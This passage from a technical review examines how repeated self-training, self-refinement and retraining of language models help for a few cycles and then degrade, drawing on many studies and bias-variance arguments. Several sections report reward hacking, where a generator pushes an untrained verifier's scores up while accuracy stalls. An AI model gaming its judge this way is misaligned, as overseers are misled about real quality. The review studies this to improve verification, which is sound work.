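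The number of iterations that produce gains depends on where counting begins. Chen and colleagues note that other work, including the self-rewarding experiments of Yuan and colleagues, reports gains for up to three iterations. They count those three iterations as two of their own cycles, because their models had already completed one round of DPO.

### Higher accuracy, less variety

A model can also keep improving on the task it trains for while getting worse in other ways. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, call this "self-improvement reversal". They trained Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on maths, general knowledge and short programming tasks. Each model sampled 50 answers per question, and the researchers sorted them using the known correct answers, so a faulty judge couldn't have caused the reversal.

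They compared fine-tuning on the right answers, DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and alternating between the two. All three methods shared the same first iteration, which used the dataset's own solutions. Pass@1 generally rose for four or five iterations, then levelled off or fell slightly. For example, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% after the first iteration to a peak of 72.8%.

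Wu and colleagues then took the problems that a later version of Mistral solved and the first version had missed, and let the first version try each one up to 64 times. Its chance of solving them at least once came close to 100%. The training had apparently mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. This test is informative for GSM8K, but means little for the five-option general-knowledge questions, where 64 guesses would almost always include the right one.

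The model's answers became less diverse under all three methods. They used fewer distinct phrases, had more similar meanings and, in maths, contained fewer different equations. This was true of both right and wrong answers. A user who wants one answer to a familiar kind of problem might not notice, but a method that samples many answers and picks the best would have less variety to choose from.

The effect on transfer depended on the training method. After training on GSM8K, Mistral was tested on harder algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Its accuracy fell with repeated fine-tuning and with the alternating method, but rose with DPO.

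Wu and colleagues argue that DPO's gain on easy problems came at the expense of hard ones. Their evidence is the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest. That ratio can grow even when both levels improve. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on easy problems and from 10% to 12% on hard ones, the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.80. A larger ratio shows that hard problems benefited less, but not that the model became worse at them.

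### Three to five cycles on medical questions

Zhong and colleagues tested whether accuracy on the training task eventually falls too. They used STaR and ReST-EM, which fine-tune a model on its own correct solutions. STaR samples one solution per question, and ReST-EM sampled ten in this experiment. They also ran repeated DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions. All three methods checked the solutions against known answers. The table gives accuracy on MedQA.

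| Method and model | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.1 | 36.0 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| STaR, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| ReST-EM, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.1 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 45.5 |
| ReST-EM, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.1 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 43.9 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 60.6 |

STaR had no clear effect in either direction, given a standard error of about 1.4 points for each score on the 1,273-question test. ReST-EM helped both models, and the smaller one was still improving in cycle 3. DPO kept helping the smaller model but left the larger one below its starting score.

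Zhong and colleagues extended the two fine-tuning methods to five cycles with the smaller model. Accuracy rose and then declined with both methods. Since cycle 3 had produced the best scores so far, the decline must have begun in cycle 4 or 5.

Each cycle of STaR and ReST-EM started from the original model and trained it on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, plus the model's own latest correct solutions. Damage could not build up in the weights, so whatever caused the decline must have passed between cycles through the data.

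Zhong and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to easy questions. Their method collects more correct solutions to hard questions and removes repetitive reasoning. Accuracy rose through all five cycles with this method, though by less each time. This supports their explanation, but because the method makes both changes at once, some or all of the improvement may come from removing repetitive reasoning.

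Repeated DPO had a larger effect on transfer. Qwen2.5-7B models trained on GSM8K scored 52.6% on MedQA after one cycle, 48.4% after two and 41.3% after three, while accuracy on GSM8K itself stayed near 92%. Part of this loss may come from the answer format. GSM8K answers are numbers, MedQA answers are option letters, and the grading program marked any answer it couldn't read as wrong.

A second transfer test is less informative. Models trained on MedQA scored 23.7%, 22.6% and 22.5% on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. Guessing would score about 25% on its four-option questions, so the models had almost no ability on GPQA to lose.

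### Rise and collapse when tests provide the reward

The steepest drop in performance on a training task came from reinforcement learning on code. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises the probability of rewarded outputs. Each step was in effect a very small retraining cycle, in which the model wrote 16 programs per problem and a grader ran them and gave each a reward of 1 or 0.

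In one 200-step run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by the end. The problems and the reward stayed the same.

Grader errors are unlikely to be the main cause, because a model that exploits them keeps earning a high reward, and here the reward collapsed. Lin suggests that the model narrowed its output to a few brittle patterns and lost some of its general programming knowledge. This is plausible, but pass@1 was the only metric tracked during training, so the results don't show that diversity fell first.

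The results of further training depended heavily on the model's state at the start. Lin took copies of the model from steps 50, 100 and 150 of the long training run and trained each for another 20 steps. The step-50 copy ended at 81%, the step-100 copy at 77% and the step-150 copy at zero.

Penalizing KL divergence from the model at the start of each training block did not prevent collapse. Over three consecutive 50-step blocks, the model ended at 6%, 75% and 22% without a penalty, and at 7%, 10% and 8% with a fixed penalty. Lin's explanation is that the penalty kept the model in each block close to a version that was already damaged.

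#### Ten blocks in a row

The 200-step run used a single random seed. Lin's repeated experiments used ten blocks of 20 steps, each starting from the model the previous block produced. The table gives final pass@1 for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training method | Average (%) | 95% confidence interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8 | 5.2–18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2 | 14.1–28.0 | 3 |
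| GRPO | 20.7 | 15.7–25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0 | 0.0–28.1 | 3 |

Early stopping started each new block from the best model of the previous one and ended it three steps after the point where the previous block had peaked. The GRPO algorithm compares each program's reward with the average for other programs written for the same problem. Either change nearly doubled the final score. But the long run had started at 25%, so on average the changes limited the loss without producing a lasting gain.

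Combining them improved on GRPO alone in two of the three seeds, by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The third seed was doing well after nine blocks but fell to zero in the tenth.

On a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, REINFORCE alone ended at 4.9%, GRPO at 6.8% and early stopping at 8.2%. A rule that acted only between blocks, by choosing which version to keep and shortening the next block after a bad result, did slightly better, at 9.5%. On the 7B model, the same rule did not clearly improve on REINFORCE alone.

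#### How large the collapse really was

Pass@1 fell less in the repeated runs than in the single run. On average, it peaked at 34% within a block and ended at 17%, and no block lost more than 50 points. The average drop was similar with GRPO (16.5 points) and REINFORCE (17.6 points).

Some of the drop could be noise. The highest of 20 noisy readings will normally be above the last one even if the model never changes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected difference is about 1.9 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of nine points would produce an average drop of about 17 points. The scores also did not decline steadily. Under REINFORCE, the average at the end of a block moved between 11% and 23%, with no clear trend over the ten blocks.

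Other figures also give reason for caution. In the three-block experiment, the model without a penalty ended the first block at 6% but began the second at 63%, although the second block is supposed to start from the first block's model. 7B models trained for five blocks scored 12.3% on one held-out set of Python problems but 41.5% on another. A 32B model without this training scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets, so a difference in difficulty can't easily explain the gap.

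The noise also makes early stopping harder to judge. In a simulation on the recorded REINFORCE scores, stopping after three consecutive declines gave 34.2%. That figure is probably inflated by luck because it is the highest score before the stop, so the 22.2% from actual training is a better guide.

Lin's results support the claim that a real loss occurs under REINFORCE in this set-up, and they show that the choice of algorithm and stopping point can reduce it. They are weaker evidence that a model will usually lose almost everything it has learned. In a short trial with Gemma-3-4B, the score also rose from zero to 32.8% and fell back to zero within 20 steps, but that trial also used only one seed.

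### When repeated training changes little

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that training a model on its own output usually doesn't make its faults grow, even though errors can accumulate over generations in regression. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

The researchers gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone or misanthropy, by training them on a small set of examples. Each model then answered ordinary questions about work, health and personal problems, and its answers became the training data for the next version. Unlike the methods above, this one used no judge, and the researchers trained on all the answers. They started each cycle from the original model.

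GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait out of 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in cycle 4 or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model trained to have it.

Most traits faded or stayed about the same. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the mystical tone stayed roughly constant, and with enough data it lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. A few runs with very little data amplified a trait, but small changes could reverse the result. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but almost disappeared by cycle 6 when it had trained on 26.

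A second set of experiments used freely written documents in place of answers, to imitate a model learning from AI-written text on the internet. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. In both kinds of fine-tuning, amplifying a trait generally made the text less coherent. In one run, the model reached nearly the highest possible score for luckiness by writing little except lucky emojis.

DPO gave different results. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newer version better. Traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when training continued from the latest weights, but mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original weights. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there growth stopped after the second cycle.

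This form of DPO encourages amplification by design, since every pair rewards moving further from the original model, but it still shows that small changes in the same direction can add up when training continues from the latest weights. Restarting was also safer in iterated RLHF, where developers refresh the reward model each cycle. But restarting doesn't remove the problem if the data keep getting narrower, as the five cycles of STaR and ReST-EM show.

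These experiments measured personality traits, and coherence was the only ability they tested. In most runs, repeating the process was not enough to strengthen a tendency. A tendency was much more likely to strengthen when one kind of answer was consistently preferred and the weights carried over from each round to the next.

### Where "two or three cycles" comes from

The experiments measured different kinds of loss, which began at different times. A dash means there is no figure for that measure over the repeated cycles.

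| Set-up | Score on the training task | Other abilities | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 judging its own maths answers | Gains nearly gone after two or three cycles | – | Falls |
| DICE and prompted scores, general instructions | All four runs lower in cycle 3 than in cycle 2 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B, known answers | Rises, then levels off or slips after four or five iterations | Algebra falls with fine-tuning, rises with DPO | Falls |
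| STaR and ReST-EM, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Falls after cycle 3 | – | – |
| DPO with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Medical accuracy below its start in cycle 3; maths holds steady | Medical accuracy falls from cycle 2 after maths training | – |
| REINFORCE on code, single 200-step run | Peaks around step 50, then falls almost to zero | – | – |

Song and colleagues provide the best evidence that gains end within two or three cycles, but they don't show a loss of ability, and their result comes from one old model family on two sets of maths problems. The strongest evidence that ability declines by then is the third-cycle drop with DICE and the 7B model's decline on MedQA under DPO. However, ReST-EM was still improving in cycle 3, and the models in *Progress or Regress?* generally improved for longer.

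The amount of training in a cycle also varies. In DICE, a cycle was 300 steps on 9,600 pairs. In the STaR and ReST-EM experiments, it was three passes through a dataset that could contain more than 50,000 solutions. Lin's model peaked after about 50 steps, each with newly sampled programs, which could be counted as one cycle or 50. The count of two or three cycles therefore comes from particular set-ups and may not hold in others. Splitting the same training into smaller cycles would change the count even if the model's abilities rose and fell at the same point in training.

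## The comparison with the bias-variance trade-off

A loop that helps for a few rounds and then does harm looks like overfitting, in which a statistical model picks up the useful patterns in its data and then starts to learn the noise. Statisticians explain overfitting with the bias-variance trade-off. Imagine training a model on many different random samples and comparing its predictions with the outcomes. Then

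expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions differ from sample to sample, and noise is randomness in the outcome that no prediction could remove. A straight line drawn through curved data has high bias, because more data would not make it bend. A curve that passes through every data point has high variance, because a new sample would produce a different curve.

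### When the number of rounds is the trade-off

The trade-off usually concerns how flexible a model is, but the number of rounds can play the same role. Suppose we want to estimate a quantity μ and have one noisy reading of it, y. The reading is right on average and has variance σ². We start with an estimate f of zero and repeatedly move it a fraction λ of the way towards the reading:

f ← f + λ(y − f).

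Each round leaves a share 1 − λ of the remaining gap, so after m rounds the estimate is (1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ) · y. This gives

- bias² = (1 − λ)²ᵐ · μ²
- variance = σ² · (1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ)²

The table uses μ = 1, σ² = 0.25 and λ = 0.5. It measures error against μ itself, so there is no noise term.

| Round | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
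| 2 | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.203 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.191 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.220 | 0.224 |
| Limit | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Two rounds are best because they move the estimate 75% of the way to the reading, close to the ideal of μ²/(μ² + σ²), or 80%. When the reading is noisier, fewer rounds are better. If σ² were 4, even the first round would raise the error, from 1 to 1.25.

### Boosting and early stopping

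Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, found this trade-off in L2 boosting, a widely used statistical method. L2 boosting fits a simple model to the data, fits the same kind of model to the remaining errors, adds the two, and repeats. The example above is the same procedure with a single data point.

With many data points, the simple model fits some patterns faster than others, so each pattern has its own λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 for a broad trend and 0.05 for a fine wiggle. After five steps, boosting has fitted 97% of the trend in the data but only 23% of the wiggle. If the trend is mostly real and the wiggle mostly noise, this is a good time to stop. Stopping before the procedure fits the data fully is called early stopping.

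Bühlmann and Yu showed that bias shrinks exponentially with the number of boosting steps, while variance grows by ever smaller amounts. The error curve is therefore nearly flat after its lowest point, so running somewhat too long adds little error. They still advise against boosting until nothing changes, because the result then reproduces the data exactly, including the noise, and the expected error reaches the noise variance σ².

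### Which errors in a judge produce a peak

In self-refinement, μ corresponds to the answer the user wants and y to the answer the judge's feedback leads towards. Each round moves the draft part of the way to y. A first draft often has faults that both the user and the judge would object to, so early rounds help. Once those faults are gone, more of the remaining criticism reflects standards specific to the judge, and later rounds fit the draft to those standards.

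This works only if the judge makes the same error about a draft every time. The table compares four kinds of judge, again with μ = 1 and λ = 0.5. A single reading from any of them has an expected squared error of 0.25, so they are equally accurate in a single test.

| Judge's error | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random for each item, then fixed | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.203 | 0.207 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
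| New random error every round | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.141 | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Always 0.5 too high | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.098 | 0.205 | 0.250 |
| Always 0.5 too low | 1.000 | 0.563 | 0.391 | 0.316 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

When the judge's error is new each round, further rounds keep helping because each reading partly cancels the errors in earlier ones. Shrinking the steps over time could reduce the error to zero. If the loop averaged its readings, ten rounds would reduce the error to 0.025.

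A judge that is always 0.5 too high or too low makes the same error on every item. This error is bias, and no number of rounds removes it. Self-bias, which grew over ten rounds in tests by Xu and colleagues, is partly this kind of error. If the judge is too low, the draft's error falls steadily and levels off. If the judge is too high, the draft's error falls and then rises, because the draft passes close to the right answer before reaching the wrong one.

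A peak in quality is therefore weak evidence that variance is growing. The judge that always scores too high produces a sharper peak than the one with random errors, even though its variance stays at zero. Heavy-tailed scoring errors and averaging over questions that respond differently to revision can also make quality fall. Scores from one judge can't distinguish these causes, but comparing its errors on many items would show whether they have the same sign.

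*LUCID* (2026) provides limited evidence that noisy corrections matter. Its method repeatedly corrects a language model's evaluations of reasoning steps, using a statistical model estimated from labelled examples. With 10,000 labels, the first round produced over 99% of the total reduction in error. With only 200, the gains were modest and noisy, and rounds 2 and 3 slightly increased the error. The trade-off would predict this, because fewer labels make the corrections noisier.

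### Farming advice over ten rounds

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the analogy to refinement by a language model. They expected explanations to have an ideal level of detail, because too little would mislead the reader and too much would overwhelm them.

They tested this on data from a Japanese rice farm. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for farmers based on a chart of the factors that influenced yield. In each of ten further rounds, it wrote code for more analyses, received the results, and rewrote the advice. Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, without knowing which round each came from.

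The average score rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 in round 3, then fell to 2.64 by round 10. The early gains came largely from more specific advice. The first version recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, while the third revision gave water depths in centimetres and temperatures at which to act. Later versions became wordier, and the score for conciseness fell from a high of 4.83 to 2.33. They also included more about costs, although the data contained no economic information.

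Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the vagueness of the early versions as bias, and the wordiness and unsupported economic claims of the later ones as variance. The scores are good evidence that quality rose and then fell, but they don't measure bias or variance. Variance would show up as differences between repeated runs, and the crop scientists scored only one series of versions. If the later versions in ten more runs were all wordy and contained made-up costs, those faults would be bias.

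The drop is also steeper than boosting would suggest. In the single-reading example, the error can end higher than it started only if σ² is greater than μ², meaning the judge's error is larger than the faults in the first draft. The plateaus of the commercial reasoning models on RefineBench look more like a boosting curve.

Overfitting in the ordinary sense may still have contributed. By round 10, Claude had drawn 93 charts from only 66 observations, and some of its precise thresholds might have changed with another sample of fields. Repeating the process on different subsets of the data would test this.

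### Repeated self-distillation

Repeated training can also err in the opposite direction, towards answers that are too simple. In self-distillation, a new model with the same design trains on the old model's predictions for the same inputs. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analyzed repeated self-distillation with a training method that favors smooth functions. Each new model is therefore a smoother version of the one before.

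The single reading can illustrate this too. Suppose the first model reproduces y exactly, and each later one keeps 90% of its predecessor's estimate.

| Cycle | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.203 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.164 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.133 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 0.424 | 0.030 | 0.455 |

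The error is again lowest after two passes, but now variance falls while bias grows. Mobahi and colleagues proved that repeated self-distillation uses fewer and fewer basis functions to represent the solution, until the solution collapses to zero. In their toy example, they fitted 11 noisy points from a sine wave. The fit improved at first, then became too smooth, and collapsed after four rounds.

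In neural networks that classify images, test accuracy similarly rose for a while and then declined. Accuracy on the original training labels also fell, whereas an overfitting model would have matched those labels increasingly well. Test accuracy alone could not have distinguished this decline from overfitting.

A similar check is possible in self-refinement. If the judge's score rises while true quality falls, this suggests reward hacking. If both fall, the loop may instead be losing detail or drifting from the task.

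The decline in self-distillation is avoidable if the original labels remain available. In *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) trained each new model on a mixture of the true labels and the old model's predictions. They proved that choosing the best mixture in every cycle prevents the error from rising. Giving the predictions a weight of zero reproduces the original model, so the best weight can't do worse.

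Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) showed in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* that several cycles of self-distillation can cut the avoidable part of the error by a factor as large as the number of input variables. On real regression tasks, the method reduced squared error by up to 47%. Self-refinement has no equivalent of the true labels used in self-distillation unless it receives outside feedback.

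### When answers become more alike

Self-distillation may be the better comparison when repeated revision makes answers more alike. For example, if ten runs start from different drafts and end with nearly the same essay, variance has fallen, but bias may have grown if that essay is too formal for the user.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, explain this with a chain of learners that all start with the same prior beliefs. Each learner studies examples written by the previous one, picks the most probable explanation, and writes examples for the next. They proved that a long enough chain settles on a single explanation that the learners' prior beliefs already favored. If a model slightly prefers one of two good writing styles, the other can therefore disappear.

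Filtering the examples can rule out bad explanations, but the chain still converges on one of the remaining explanations. Ren and colleagues suggest stopping early or adding examples of the styles that are disappearing. They list *Self-Refine* among the methods their theory might partly explain, though the method doesn't fit exactly because its learners pass on criticism as well as examples.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, found a related trade-off in retraining. In their linear regression model, each cycle generates new data, and a verifier discards points that are too far from its own estimate of the true relationship. This reduces variance by removing implausible data, but it also pulls the model's estimate towards the verifier's. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model's estimate eventually reaches the verifier's,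 even if the verifier's is wrong. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the final estimate.

With a slightly biased verifier, the early gains can therefore come from lower variance and the later losses from higher bias. The order is reversed in the single-reading example, where the early gains come from lower bias. Two loops with the same rise and fall may therefore need different remedies. For example, a panel of judges can average out variance but not a bias that all the judges share.

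Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 cycles on its own best images. Verifiers trained on more real images produced larger improvements, while weaker ones led to an early plateau or a decline. In a test with a small language model, filtered retraining improved news summaries for several cycles and then levelled off. But the verifier compared the summaries with reference versions, so the test shows little about what a biased judge would do.

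### Errors that add up from cycle to cycle

Without a verifier or real data, retraining can make a model worse from the very first cycle. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, analyzed this in linear regression. Model collapse is the severe loss of quality that can result when models train on earlier models' output. In their set-up, each model learns from labels that the previous one produced, with fresh noise added. With more examples than input variables and no regularization, the final model's error after n cycles is approximately

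σ² · φ/(1 − φ) + n · σ₀² · φ₀/(1 − φ₀).

The first term is the ordinary error from training on real data. φ is the number of input variables divided by the number of training examples for the final model, and σ² is the noise in its labels. φ₀ and σ₀² are the same quantities for the earlier models.

Suppose there are 300 input variables, 1,000 examples for the final model and 600 for each earlier one, with σ = 0.1 and σ₀ = 0.2. The ordinary error is about 0.004, and each cycle adds 0.04. After five cycles the error is about 0.204, almost 50 times the ordinary error.

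All of this added error is variance. In the single-reading example, fresh noise did no lasting damage because every round took a new reading of μ, which made old errors fade. Here each model is trained only on its predecessor's labels, so nothing corrects the earlier errors and they add up.

Bias can also grow if the earlier models have fewer examples than input variables, because each one recovers only part of the true relationship. With half as many examples as variables and new inputs in each cycle, the added error after one, two and three cycles is 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the error from always predicting zero. This happens even without noise in the labels. If every cycle reuses the same inputs, the loss occurs only once.

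*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that error in linear regression grows steadily and without limit if each cycle's data replace the last, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), that limit is π²/6, or about 1.645, times the avoidable error of the first model. With equal amounts of data per cycle, the newest data make up 1/n of the total after n cycles and so add only 1/n² as much variance as the first cycle's data. The total variance is therefore proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6.

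These results concern retraining without a judge. In self-refinement, the user's request normally stays in the prompt and can keep the drafts close to the task. Javaji and colleagues left the request out of the prompt in their eleven-round experiments, so those experiments are closer to the regression case.

### Bias and variance in reasoning models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured bias and variance in the errors of language models. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, general knowledge and software repair.

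They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model. Some of the differences between answers came from random sampling, and on the multiple-choice benchmarks the worked examples in the prompt also varied. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how far its individual answers differ from that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is

variance / (bias² + variance).

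Suppose the right answer to a question is A. A model that always answers B has an error-incoherence of 0, because its mistake is completely consistent. If another model chooses A, B and C equally often, half of its squared error is bias and half is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. The main results use a decomposition based on KL divergence, but versions based on squared error gave similar results.

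Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every kind of task. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could explain part of the rise. But the pattern also appeared when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

By contrast, a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An attempt may run long because the model's reasoning has already become confused, so the length of an attempt doesn't show what extra reasoning would do.

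As theory predicts, when o4-mini's answers on GPQA were averaged, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. Averaging independent attempts can therefore remove inconsistent mistakes, but not those that the model makes every time.

None of this tests self-refinement, because the models were not given their earlier answers to revise and no judge scored successive drafts. Variance can make up a larger share of the error without increasing. If bias² falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and variance falls from 0.2 to 0.15, variance's share rises from 40% to 60%.

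The two uses of "variance" also differ. In the single-reading example, a judge's fixed quirk about one item counts as variance because it differs from item to item. Hägele and colleagues ask the same model the same question repeatedly, so a mistake that recurs every time counts as bias. Their variance is closer to the fresh noise that more readings can average out.

*LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) comes closer to a test, because it reports the spread of results after each round. Over three rounds, language-model agents revised mathematical models of how materials deform. For skin, average accuracy rose with each round and the spread fell slightly. For two rubber datasets, the spread was too large to show a trend. The skin results don't fit the idea that later rounds add variance, but a spread in accuracy is not the same as variance in the answers, and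 three rounds may have been too few for a decline to appear.

A direct test would run the same refinement loop many times on each question and calculate bias and variance after every round. Repeating it with several judges would show how much of the remaining error is specific to one judge and how much they share.

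## What keeps further rounds useful, and when to stop

Refinement can keep improving accuracy beyond two or three rounds. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B refine its answers to very hard problems for up to 20 rounds. Accuracy kept rising if they had first trained the judge to find mistakes, but soon levelled off when the same model judged without that training.

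### Learning to find mistakes from a reference solution

In this loop, a verifier reads the latest solution, accepts or rejects it, and writes feedback. After a rejection, the generator writes a new solution from the problem, the rejected solution and the feedback. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or the rounds run out.

Known final answers can teach a verifier that a solution is wrong, but not where it went wrong. Self-trained verification fills this gap with two copies of one model. The teacher receives a reference solution along with the attempt, so it can find a mistake by comparing them. The student receives only the problem and the attempt. Training works as follows:

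- The generator attempts a training problem.
- The student writes a verdict and feedback on the attempt.
- The teacher, with the reference solution in its prompt, assigns its own probabilities to the words of that feedback.
- An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

With x for the problem, y for the attempt and y* for the reference solution, training minimizes

D(student(x, y), teacher(x, y, y*)) + λ · L.

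D measures how far apart the two distributions over verdicts and feedback are, L is a second loss that favors correct verdicts, and λ is the weight on L. After training, the student works without reference solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan sorted their test problems by how often Qwen3-8B solved them in 32 attempts. It solved the "hard" problems less than 20% of the time and the "hardest" ones never. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and the results for both verifiers are from after refinement. A dash means the paper shows the value only in a chart.

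| Problems | No refinement | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier | Qwen3-32B, no refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, hardest | 1.5 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 8.9 |
| Science, hard | 11.5 | 11.4 | 42.4 | 25.1 |
| Maths, hardest | – | – | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Maths, hard | – | 20.6 | 27.4 | 17.8 |

On the hardest science problems, the loop with the trained verifier still failed almost four times out of five, but it did better than a model four times as large. In maths, training the verifier roughly doubled accuracy on the hardest problems and raised it by a third on the hard ones.

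The untrained verifier's scores kept rising with each round while accuracy stalled, the usual sign of reward hacking. The trained verifier was much harder to exploit. When both accepted the same share of solutions, the ones the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be right.

The trained verifier's feedback improved results separately from its more accurate verdicts. In one test, Wu and Raghunathan used the correct verdicts throughout and varied only the feedback. On the hard maths problems, feedback from the untrained model raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a message saying only that the solution appeared to be incorrect. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

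Simpler training methods worked less well. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped slightly, and training it to copy the teacher's feedback didn't help. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a verifier trained by copying does poorly once it has to continue from its own words, much as models trained on collected corrections did worse on their own mistakes.

Self-trained verification reduces the errors that a generator and a judge share, even though both start as the same model. It needs training problems with reference solutions, and the experiments covered only maths and science with small Qwen3 models. The verifier could be smaller than the generator. With a trained 4B verifier, the 8B generator reached 26.4% on the hard maths problems, close to the 27.4% it reached with an 8B verifier.

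Wu and Raghunathan also trained a generator inside the loop, rewarding it when its final answer was correct. They started from a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its first drafts improved from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard maths problems. On the hardest problems, it reached 27.3% by the last round, compared with 16.1% for a generator given more of the ordinary training.

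Pass@k generally rose for the first ten rounds, but even with this generator it later peaked and fell for larger values of k. The peak came later on harder problems, so the best number of rounds depends on a problem's difficulty.

### Refining compared with sampling again

Wu and Raghunathan also compared r rounds of refinement with r + 1 independent attempts, from which the verifier chose one it accepted. Refinement did better with the original generator and with the one trained inside the loop. Independent attempts did better with the generator that had received only ordinary reinforcement learning and had not been trained to use feedback. Both methods produced the same number of solutions, but they used only roughly equal compute because refinement prompts also include an earlier solution and feedback.

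*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) shows a larger apparent advantage for refinement. Its method refines each of eight independent attempts for four rounds, with no outside verifier, then picks the most common of the eight refined answers. The table compares this with a vote among eight unrefined attempts and with a version that rewrites each attempt without a written critique.

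| Model and test | Vote, no refinement | Refined without critique | Refined with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AMC | 17.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

Most of the gain remained without the critique. The small model may have benefited mainly from more chances to finish its working or state its answer properly.

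Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods used the same number of starting attempts but very different amounts of computation. Each refinement round calls the model three times, to continue the reasoning, criticize it and correct it. One refined attempt therefore takes 13 calls and eight take 104, while the simple vote takes eight. A fair test would give the simple vote about 100 attempts. In earlier tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a vote among fresh answers kept improving while a refinement loop got worse.

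Voting removes one cause of decline. If a round spoils one of the eight attempts, the other seven can outvote it. Voting can't help when most attempts contain the same mistake.

More rounds did not reliably help here either. With eight attempts, Ministral-8B scored 45.0%, 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0% on AMC after two, three, four and five rounds. The scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of only 40 problems, so the best and worst scores would differ by four problems.

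### Proof checkers

Software tests keep code from getting worse during repeated repair because the loop leaves passing programs alone. Proof checkers can do something similar in mathematics. In the programming language Lean, for example, a computer can check that every step of a proof follows from the ones before.

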